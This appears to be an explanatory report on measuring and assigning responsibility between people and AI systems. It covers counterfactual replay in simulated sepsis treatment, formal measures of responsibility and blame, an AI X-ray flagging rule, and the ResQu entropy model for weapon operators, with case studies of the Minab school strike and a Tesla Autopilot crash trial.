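45.6% of the effect passes through later decisions and 54.4% through the patient's state. The theorem holds for every case the model covers because the result of the mixed replay appears in both terms and cancels.

The mixed replay could never happen in a hospital, because the clinician and the AI give treatments suited to a patient who received vasopressors at step 10, and this patient did not. The split also depends on the order in which the two routes are added. Suppose a replay that gave vasopressors at step 10 but kept all the later treatments as actually given would succeed with a probability of 0.60. Adding the patient's state first would then attribute 0.60 to the state and only 0.22 to later decisions. The 45.6% share therefore applies to only one order. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, would give a third result.

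### Dividing each part further

The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. They first calculate each one's agent-specific effect by changing only that agent's later decisions and keeping the other's as they were. This requires three versions of events: what happened, what would have happened after the override, and a mixture in which one agent acts as it would have after the override and the other acts as it actually did.

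In the example, the larger share of the 0.374 goes to the AI. The researchers suggest that a clinician might reasonably foresee how a treatment will affect the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. Excusing the clinician for the AI's responses would leave them with 73.5% of the blame for their decision. That figure implies this division:

| Route | Part of the effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
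| The AI's later recommendations | 0.217 | 26.5% |
| The clinician's later decisions | 0.157 | 19.1% |
| The patient's state | 0.446 | 54.4% |

The 26.5% is the part of the missed override's benefit that would have come through the AI's later recommendations, not the AI's share of the blame for the failed treatment. The table does not include the AI's bad recommendation at step 10. If the AI had recommended vasopressors and the clinician had accepted, the patient would have received the same drugs as with an override, with the same 82% chance of success. Either the AI or the clinician could have prevented the failure, as with the 40 insurance errors that passed through both stages.

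The discount for the clinician is also debatable. A clinician doesn't have to predict the AI's exact recommendations to know that a patient in better condition will probably be easier to treat.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, choosing actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect of the clinician and the AI, but their separate effects did not, with discrepancies of up to 95%. As the clinician's trust in the AI rose, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. This is sensible if the share measures causal contribution, because such a clinician never changes a treatment. It would be perverse if the share measured responsibility, because a clinician who neglected a duty to review recommendations would get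 the lowest share.

In earlier experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at cases where a different recommendation from the AI would have greatly improved the outcome. Even when the clinician's trust was fairly high (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), the effect through the clinician's decisions alone exceeded 0.75 in almost 40% of these cases. It therefore matters to separate the agents, because judging the AI by the total effect would often mean judging the clinician's responses too.

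For the 0.446 that passes through the patient's state, the researchers use intrinsic causal contributions. These measure how much uncertainty about the effect would disappear if we knew the noise at each step:

step's part = (variance removed by knowing the noise at that step ÷ total variance) × effect

Variance measures how widely the effect differs between replays. In the example, step 13 accounts for almost all of the 0.446. Knowing what the patient's state would have been at that step would remove nearly all the uncertainty, much more than knowing any earlier state would. In a separate analysis of 437 actions, a few states usually accounted for most of the effect.

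An investigator could use this to choose which moment to study most closely, but that moment need not be the medical turning point. If vasopressors were certain to raise the patient's blood pressure at step 11, and the patient could not have recovered without them, step 11 would still get no credit for the rise because the rise was certain.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The sepsis analysis builds on earlier attempts to define responsibility with causal models. A simple "but for" test fails when several people each do enough to produce an outcome, because changing what any one of them did makes no difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, address this by counting how far each person was from being decisive:

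degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this person. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so N is 5 and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so the six voters who cast them each have a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

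The six decisive voters' degrees add up to 6, so these degrees are not shares. If we treat the 82% in the sepsis case as certainty, the clinician has a degree of 1 for not overriding the AI. The AI also has a degree of 1 if the clinician would have accepted a better recommendation. If three clinicians voted on each recommendation and all three approved the bad one, each would have a degree of 1/2. Adding reviewers reduces each person's degree even if the treatment is just as bad. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly captures how people assign responsibility.

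Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that one of them has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who gives a drug without knowing that it has a dangerous side effect has no blame relative to what they knew. But if the side effect is well documented, a lawyer could argue that blame should be judged by what the doctor should have known, and it would then be high.

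This distinction matters for the 82% because the replay infers the noise from the patient's bad outcome, evidence the clinician did not have at step 10. In the example with treatments A and B, the doctor could know only that B's survival rate was 20 percentage points higher. Judging the doctor's decision by the replay figure would introduce hindsight bias. An investigator can use the replay to help establish what caused the outcome, but needs the probabilities available at the time to judge the decision.

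Blame can also disappear in a group. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each believes their own choice makes no difference. Each therefore has almost no individual blame, although together they destroyed the fishery.

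Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and reduce the blame if coordination would have been costly:

group blameworthiness = fall in the probability of harm × (w − extra cost) / w

The parameter w sets how much cost counts as an excuse. If w is 100, and coordinating at an extra cost of 20 would have cut the probability of losing the fish from 95% to 15%, the group's blameworthiness is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. If the fishermen could not coordinate because they had no common language, the group's blameworthiness would be close to zero. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness between the members.

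In another of their examples, a committee rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Two members who voted no have the same beliefs about their colleagues, but switching to yes would have cost one of them four times as much as it would have cost the other. The group's blameworthiness is 0.390 in both calculations, but the member with the higher cost gets 0.073 and the other gets 0.120. This fits the common view that failing to do something easy is worse than failing to do something hard.

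Some philosophers reject the idea that individual shares must add up to the group's blame. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compares group blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and cannot be divided between them. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition allows each agent only one action, so it does not cover a clinician and an AI who respond to each other over many rounds.

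### When the AI should have asked for help

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a rule that assigns each error to someone without calculating shares. The rule applies to systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and flags uncertain cases for a person. The paper calls an error inevitable if a person working alone would also have made it, and avoidable if not.

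They tested the rule on 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A weak image-recognition model stood in for the AI, and a stronger one for the doctor.

| Type of error | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The person who decided |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

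The AI and the designer are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. The stand-in doctor would also have made more than half of these errors. Qi and colleagues admit that this attribution may seem counterintuitive, because flagging those cases would not have changed the result. They argue that responsibility should follow the standards expected of a responsible AI, which should always consider whether asking a person might help.

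A hospital deciding whether the flagging system is good enough should count all 156 errors in cases the AI didn't flag. When the AI decides not to flag a case, nobody knows whether the doctor would get it right. The stand-in doctor would have avoided 73 of these errors, or 47%, so asking the doctor had almost an even chance of helping. If the AI was equally overconfident in all 156 cases, excusing it whenever the doctor would also have failed would make its responsibility depend on luck.

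The argument is weaker for a claim about one patient. The missing flag made no difference to the 83 patients whom the doctor would also have misdiagnosed. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a much stricter definition, under which someone is responsible only if they could have guaranteed that the harm was prevented, whatever the others did. Flagging would not meet that condition for any of the 83. Even the clinician's override in the sepsis case would not, because it had only an 82% chance of success.

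Qi and colleagues overlook a simpler reason to connect the AI with these errors. The AI gave the wrong diagnosis, and because nobody reviewed it, a correct one would have been final. The errors were inevitable only in the sense that a doctor working alone would also have made them. The AI's diagnosis therefore caused the errors, but the missing flag did not. Whether the AI's developer was at fault depends on whether a reasonably good system could have recognised the disease in those images.

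The rule also makes the designer responsible for errors that no sensible system would flag. Suppose an AI is 99% confident about each of 1,000 X-rays and is right 99% of the time. It will make ten errors, and a doctor might have to read all 1,000 images to catch them. The rule holds the AI and the designer responsible for all ten, even if the hospital had good reason to accept that error rate. It would be fairer to ask whether the AI's confidence was justified and whether the threshold for flagging suited the harm a mistake could do.

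A designer could also escape responsibility by making the AI flag everything. Doctors would then be responsible for every error they would have made alone, including those no one could have avoided, and they would have far more cases to check. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents who weigh their own goals against penalties for being held responsible. A company facing this rule would have to weigh its goals against such penalties in a similar way.

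Applying the rule requires knowing what the doctor would have decided in unflagged cases. Qi and colleagues could run their stand-in for the doctor on every image, but a hospital would have to ask a radiologist to read a sample of the unflagged scans without seeing the AI's answer. The radiologist might answer differently on another day, so some errors would be inevitable only with a certain probability.

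### Why data cannot settle the counterfactual

The patient who died after treatment A had a 50% chance of surviving with B, but that figure depends on an assumption about frailty. Suppose instead that patients survive B if their score is above 0.2. The survival rate with B is still 80%, but this patient's score was between 0.6 and 1, so B would certainly have saved them. B now saves everyone whom A fails to save, but kills the 20% of patients with the lowest scores, all of whom would have survived A.

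Both models predict the same results in any trial of A and B, however large, because no patient can receive both treatments for the same illness at the same time. The survival rates alone are consistent with any answer from 50% to 100%.

To choose one answer, the sepsis researchers assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible values of each variable can be ordered so that a higher noise value never moves the variable down the order, whatever the earlier states and actions were. In the frailty example, a higher score must never help a patient, whichever treatment they receive. This rules out the second model and leaves 50% as the answer. The bail study makes a similar assumption, that cash bail never causes a crime.

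With more than two outcomes, someone also has to choose the order. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability with the actual treatment | Probability with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the patient had outcome 2. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the noise must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative treatment, the lowest quarter of noise values gives outcome 2 and the next quarter gives outcome 3, so this patient would certainly have had outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same calculation gives outcome 4 with certainty. If outcome 3 is death and outcome 4 is recovery, the choice of order determines whether the patient would have died or recovered under the alternative treatment.

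Oberst and Sontag find outcome 3 unreasonable here, because the alternative makes it less likely without changing the probability of outcome 2. They propose assuming counterfactual stability instead, which means an outcome can change only to one that has become relatively more likely. This rules out outcome 3 in this example, whereas noise monotonicity allows it because each answer satisfies that assumption under its own order.

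The sepsis simulator has no obvious correct order. For example, it isn't clear whether a patient with low blood pressure and normal oxygen should rank above or below one with normal blood pressure and low oxygen. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of orders and found similar patterns. This suggests that averages over thousands of actions don't depend much on the order, but the 82% for one patient still might. In a separate test where they knew the true model, they found that using the wrong order could greatly reduce accuracy.

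A more cautious approach is to report the range of answers that fit the data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate such ranges and also allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. They note that without extra assumptions the range is often very wide, or even runs from 0 to 100%, and that the uncertainty compounds over successive decisions. They therefore assume counterfactual stability, and also that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay. Their method then looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have given a better result under every remaining model. This is more useful to an investigator than a precise probability that depends on an arbitrary order.

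### What a real hospital would lack

The sepsis researchers knew the simulator's probabilities exactly. A hospital would have to estimate such probabilities from past patients, and it may have given the alternative treatment to few people in the same condition. Lally and colleagues describe how this could mislead an investigator. From the best estimate, the investigator might conclude that a different dose would have saved a sepsis patient, even though other estimates that fit the data equally well suggest that the patient would have died anyway.

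The simulated patient also has only four vital signs and possibly diabetes, and the researchers assume that the noise at each step is independent. A real patient could have unrecorded liver disease that makes every treatment less effective, so apparent bad luck at step 9 would make bad luck at step 11 more likely. Decisions may also depend on facts missing from the data, as in the bail study. If doctors give stronger treatments to patients who look more ill, those treatments may appear to cause deaths.

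Replaying the clinician's later decisions would be harder still. The simulated clinician follows a known rule, so the researchers can calculate its response to any state. A hospital would have to guess how a particular doctor would have responded to a patient condition that never arose. The hospital could rerun the AI if it had kept the exact version and its inputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this with AI agents, restarting a run many times from a chosen step.

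Oberst and Sontag proposed using replay more modestly, to find cases where an AI's treatment policy would probably have led to a very different outcome, so that doctors can check them against the full chart. Their simulated example exposed dangerous assumptions in a policy that looked good on average. A hospital could choose cases for review in the same way, without treating the replay's probability as a finding about the patient. To limit hindsight bias, it should hide that probability from reviewers until they have judged the original decision.

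## People who approve targets proposed by a machine

The sepsis researchers replayed one patient's treatment to see what a different decision would have changed. Someone designing a weapon needs to know before anything goes wrong how much a person who has to approve every target will affect what the weapon attacks. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but designers have lacked a way to measure the level. Douer and Meyer developed the responsibility quantification model, ResQu, to provide one.

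### Measuring the human share with entropy

In the model, the human share is whatever part of the final actions can't be predicted from everything the machine sensed, concluded and recommended. If every action can be predicted from that information, the person in the chain added nothing of their own.

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. It adds up the following over all possible outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability:

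entropy = −sum of (p × log₂ p)

A yes-or-no decision that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for two outcomes. A decision that goes the same way 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and one that always goes the same way has none. The model compares the entropy that remains once the machine's part is known with the entropy of the actions as a whole:

human share = entropy of the action given the machine's information ÷ entropy of the action

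The share is 0 if the machine's information completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is unrelated to that information. Douer and Meyer preferred this measure to the degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), because the degree of responsibility assesses a known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over future actions.

### What the model predicts for weapons

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon that detects objects, classifies each as a target or not, and alerts an operator, who makes the final decision. The operator also observes something the machine does not measure, such as an object's shape, while the machine might detect its electromagnetic signature. As in the advice experiments, sensitivity means how well the operator or the machine can tell the two kinds of case apart, which here are targets and other objects. The calculations assume that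 the operator knows how good the machine is and combines both sources of information in the best possible way.

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

In every row, the operator weighs the evidence and decides whether to attack, so the human share can be very low even when a person performs major functions. Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. A rational operator should almost always follow a much better machine, so a low share doesn't mean the operator is careless.

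The human share rises if the operator and the designers value the outcomes differently. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share was below 10% if both used similar thresholds for calling something a target. It rose to 40–50% if their thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten. An operator who cares much more than the designers about avoiding civilian deaths would have good reason to reject many of the targets the machine proposes.

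The model gives the operator the same share whether the weapon fires only if the operator approves or fires unless the operator objects, because it leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. The difference could matter a great deal if the operator has ten seconds to object. The model also generously assumes that the operator and the machine have separate information. An operator who looks at the same picture as the machine would probably add less, as with radiologists and an AI reading the same X-ray.

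### Whether random interference counts

Suppose a machine recommends yes and no equally often, and the operator reverses one recommendation in ten at random. Half the final decisions are still yes, so their entropy is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the final decision has a 90% chance of matching it. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the human share is 47%.

Douer and Meyer assume that nothing else inside the system adds noise, so their definition attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the person. The full definition also accounts for the machine's sensor readings and analysis, but these would not help predict random reversals, so the result is the same.

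The measure therefore counts random interference as a contribution. It can also give the same score to very different operators. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, half of them yes and half no. If the operator reverses 100 recommendations, half of those are also yes and half no.

| What the operator does | Final errors | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the 100 wrong recommendations | 0 | 47% |
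| Reverses 100 at random | 180 on average | 47% |
| Reverses 100 right recommendations | 200 | 47% |
| Reverses all 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Checks all 1,000 and reverses none | 100 | 0 |

The operator who reverses everything changes every decision but gets a share of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the result. So the share measures how unpredictable the person makes the final action, which can be very different from how much the person changes it. Stage removal would distinguish these operators, since it compares the number of errors each makes with the machine's 100 errors.

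The percentage is also easy to misread. Changing only 10% of the decisions gives a share of 47% here, and changing 1% would give 8%.

The operator in the weapon calculations departs from the machine only for good reasons, so these problems do not undermine the results. The problems matter when someone calculates the share from records of real people, who may have bad reasons for departing from it. Douer and Meyer treat some causal contribution by the human as a requirement for meaningful human control, but a high share alone does not show that the control is good.

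### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students in a simulated factory. Participants saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from the group of intact items, which were mostly short, or the group of defective items, which were mostly long. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. They controlled how accurate participants could be by changing how much the two groups overlapped in length. Each participant used two machines, one more accurate than the other.

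The calculated share is what the model predicts for an ideal operator. The measured share applies the same formula to what participants did. Felt responsibility is their average answer to three questions about their own contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants | Machine | Calculated | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
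| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap appeared when less accurate participants used the accurate machine. They should nearly always have followed it, but they relied heavily on their own judgment. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the machine's help, while the machine alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by copying it. Much of their 46% share was therefore harmful, like the random reversals in the worked example. Douer and Meyer think these participants overestimated their ability.

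A second experiment with 30 less accurate students repeated this result, with a calculated share of 12% and a measured share of 43%. The same students also used a machine that was just as sensitive but called items defective far more often. It showed a red light for about 80% of items, only about half of which were defective. According to the model, the students should have relied on this machine much less, with a human share of 73%, and the measured share was 85%. Their sensitivity with its help was 1.0, no better than they could have done alone, although ideal use of the machine would have raised it to 1.4.

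Participants felt more responsible when their measured share was larger, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations in the two experiments. The correlation is between six group averages, so it doesn't show that each person judged their own contribution accurately. Participants' ratings also depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who wrongly believes a machine is excellent might therefore feel less responsible than they should.

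Explanations could encourage that belief. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning seemed and how responsible they considered the AI for the outcome.

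People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent (a coefficient of 0.19, where 0 means no relationship). People who found it more transparent assigned it much more responsibility (0.66), and people who assigned it more responsibility were more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one (0.33). Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility towards the AI and so encourage over-reliance.

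The evidence for the whole sequence is weaker than for its first step. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent participants found the AI. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible was only 0.10, which could well be due to chance in a sample of 200. Participants also answered the questions after the task, so some may have called the AI responsible because they had already followed it. One question used "responsibility" and "contribution" to mean the same thing, so a high rating could be an accurate report that the AI had influenced the answer.

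### Judging one past decision

An investigator cannot calculate the average human share from a single event, because one action has no spread of outcomes to observe. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures for single events. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three probabilities: one based on the machine alone, one on the person's own observation alone, and one that combines both correctly.

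In their example, 20% of cases are real signals. The machine reports a signal, which alone would imply a probability of 72%. The person's own observation points strongly the other way and alone would imply 1%. Together they imply 8%. The measure uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

human share of information = distance from machine alone ÷ (distance from machine alone + distance from person alone)

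The two distances from the combined estimate are 0.58 and 0.16 here, so the person supplied 79% of the information. An operator who had only the machine's information would supply 0%.

The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. In the example, the person ignored the machine, and the signal turned out to be real. But rejecting the signal had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it, so the decision scores 100% despite the bad outcome. This helps an investigator avoid hindsight bias.

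The scores between 0 and 100% are less useful because they depend on the units used for costs and benefits. The formula raises e, about 2.718, to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus that of the best action. If the chosen action is worse by 0.24, it scores about 78%. In units a tenth of the size, the difference becomes 2.4 and the score falls to 9% for the same decision. An investigator would also have to put a value on civilian deaths and missed military targets before calculating a score.

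### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The attack killed at least 120 children, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, the broadcaster KEYT reported. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by mid-October, although officials had told reporters that US forces carried out the strike.

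Most of what the public knows about the decisions behind the strike comes from anonymous officials. A person familiar with the preliminary findings said US Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The military believed the site was an Iranian naval base. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

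Some warnings apparently reached the people choosing targets. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper said that forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans had approved the strike, as summarised in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

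Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, an AI targeting system made by Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, The Next Web reported.

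Headlines have simplified these accounts in opposite directions. Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* in March. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, followed in September as a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation. But its text lists over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

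Both headlines could be partly true. People had failed to update the record, and planners without AI might have chosen the same site from the same data. But AI may have let the military choose targets faster than people could check them. A correct database entry would probably have prevented the strike, and heeding the warnings might have prevented it too. The contributions therefore overlap, as with the insurance errors that passed through both stages.

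The Pentagon has not settled the matter publicly. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the failures went back years and required further examination. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (DeCamp and Common Dreams, 2026) relayed news that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, and there was no sign of a release in early December.

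### The records each explanation would need

| Explanation | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | The site's database entry, the dates of its edits and images, and which office had to update it |
| A missed note | Where the note was, and whether the people approving targets could see it |
| Ignored warnings | Who saw each warning, when, how they responded, and how many other targets carried the same warning |
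| Over-reliance on AI | Whether the software proposed or ranked this site, what the approver saw and for how long, and how approvers handled other proposals |
| A software fault | The exact version, its inputs and its outputs, so that investigators could rerun it |
| Staffing cuts | Which checks stopped, and whether they would have covered this site |

One strike cannot show that people followed the AI too often. Investigators would need a sample of the other proposals, including those that people rejected, and a reliable judgment of which were valid targets. If the records contained only approved strikes, every action would be the same, so the entropy of the actions would be zero and the ResQu formula would divide zero by zero.

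The warning log would need similar context. If nearly every target carried the same warning, users may have learned to dismiss it, as doctors do with drug alerts. But unlike a useless drug alert, which is wrong about the patient, a warning that intelligence is old is correct whenever the intelligence is old. The possible harm was also severe enough to justify a slow check.

Palantir's statement is hard to assess while the findings remain secret, and the company has an interest in the answer. Software that worked as designed could still have contributed, for instance by letting users move a target forward without responding to a warning. Investigators would then need to know who asked for that design.

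Published accuracy figures cannot fill these gaps. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. If these were unbiased yes-or-no judgments, the analysts' sensitivity would be about four times Maven's, and the human share under the ResQu model would be close to 100%. But an approver who saw only the machine's file would have supplied none of the information. The figures are also old, and they measure recognition of objects in images, whereas the reported mistake at Minab was about what the building was used for.

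Some judgments about responsibility do not depend on each stage's share of the error. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That criticism applies to the US military whether an analyst or a program put the school on the list. Blaming a particular officer would require evidence of what that officer knew and could have checked. Without it, an officer who received a file with no warnings could be blamed for a fault beyond their control.

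## A driver-assistance crash in court

Few of the records behind the Minab strike are public. Much more is public about a fatal car crash in Florida, because the victims' side sued the manufacturer, Tesla, and both sides had to present their evidence to a jury. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

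### From the road to the impact

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 assistance system, which means it steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee dropped a phone, reached down for it and drove through a T-junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

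Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Road | A mostly unlit two-lane road ended at a stop sign, visible from at least 1,000 feet |
| Software | The car detected the stop sign, the road's edge, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound a warning |
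| Warnings | A message 66 seconds before the crash told McGee that cruise control would not brake, and another appeared 1.65 seconds before it, when Autopilot shut off |
| Driver | McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, and then looked down |
| Impact | The car hit the side of the Tahoe |

At 62 mph, a car covers 1,000 feet in about 11 seconds, so a driver watching the road would have had time to stop. Both sides accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds before it happened.

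McGee also had a history of ignoring the car's warnings. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final trip, Autopilot had already locked McGee out once and was one warning away from doing so again.

### What each side argued

After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn it. Its motion and the earlier court order show how the two sides disagreed about each stage:

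| Stage | Plaintiffs | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | Drivers should decide where to use it, and only one 2019 model had such a block |
| Software | The car detected the obstacles and should have braked or sounded a warning | The braking system was designed for the rear of a vehicle in the same lane |
| Warnings | Tesla knew McGee ignored warnings but let McGee keep using Autopilot | The car warned McGee repeatedly, and its monitoring met industry standards |
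| Driver | Autopilot made drivers complacent, so inattention was predictable | McGee alone caused the crash |
| Impact | Earlier braking or a warning would have prevented the crash or reduced its speed | No 2019 car could have avoided it, especially with the driver pressing the accelerator |

The argument about roads depended partly on Tesla's manual, which told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads. But the software allowed it on the road where the crash happened. Tesla replied that the one model that blocked such use by location, a Cadillac, was different because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The Cadillac is weak evidence of what buyers expected in 2019, but good evidence that a block was technically possible.

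The dispute about the software is harder to resolve. Tesla said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. It also said that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and new accidents. If Tesla is right, the designers had never connected the braking system to these detections, so it did not fail to respond to them. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or they had failed on their own, because the systems were so closely linked.

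It was also hard to prove that Autopilot had made McGee inattentive. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would not have used the phone without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. In testimony that helped both sides, McGee reported expecting the car to stop for obstacles but also knowing that stopping at the sign was the driver's job.

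The plaintiffs based a more specific argument on the lockouts. Their other expert, Alan Moore, proposed disabling Autopilot's steering for a week after three lockouts. McGee had enough lockouts to trigger that rule several times, so it might well have kept Autopilot off on the day of the crash. This would not prove that McGee would have watched the road.

Bloom let the jury decide the design claim. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries, but not that it was the only or main cause.

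### The dispute over the car's data

Without the car's data, which they obtained, the plaintiffs could not have argued that the car had detected the Tahoe. They had asked for call logs and for video with the software's detections marked on it. According to another order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla told them it did not have access to two of the car's computers and believed the Florida Highway Patrol had them. The two sides went before a magistrate judge in March 2024 and again in May.

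A forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs eventually recovered the evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data was not there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. At trial, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had hidden the data because it knew it was at fault. Tesla objected that the court had found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, and that the accusation had turned the jury against the company.

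The detections in the data helped to explain what the car did before the crash. Tesla's handling of the data afterwards could not have contributed to the crash, but it could affect how much jurors trusted the company. Cummings told reporters that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up, but she was not in the jury room, so her comment is weak evidence of what the jurors thought.

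Other drivers may lose such evidence before anyone examines it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car until they know what happened.

### From 33% to $243 million

Comparative fault is a legal rule that divides responsibility for a harm among the parties at fault. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own percentage of the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the victims' losses. The jury put those losses at $129 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) is found liable in fatal Autopilot crash*.

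| | Jury's total | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Benavides' side | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla | | $242.6 million |

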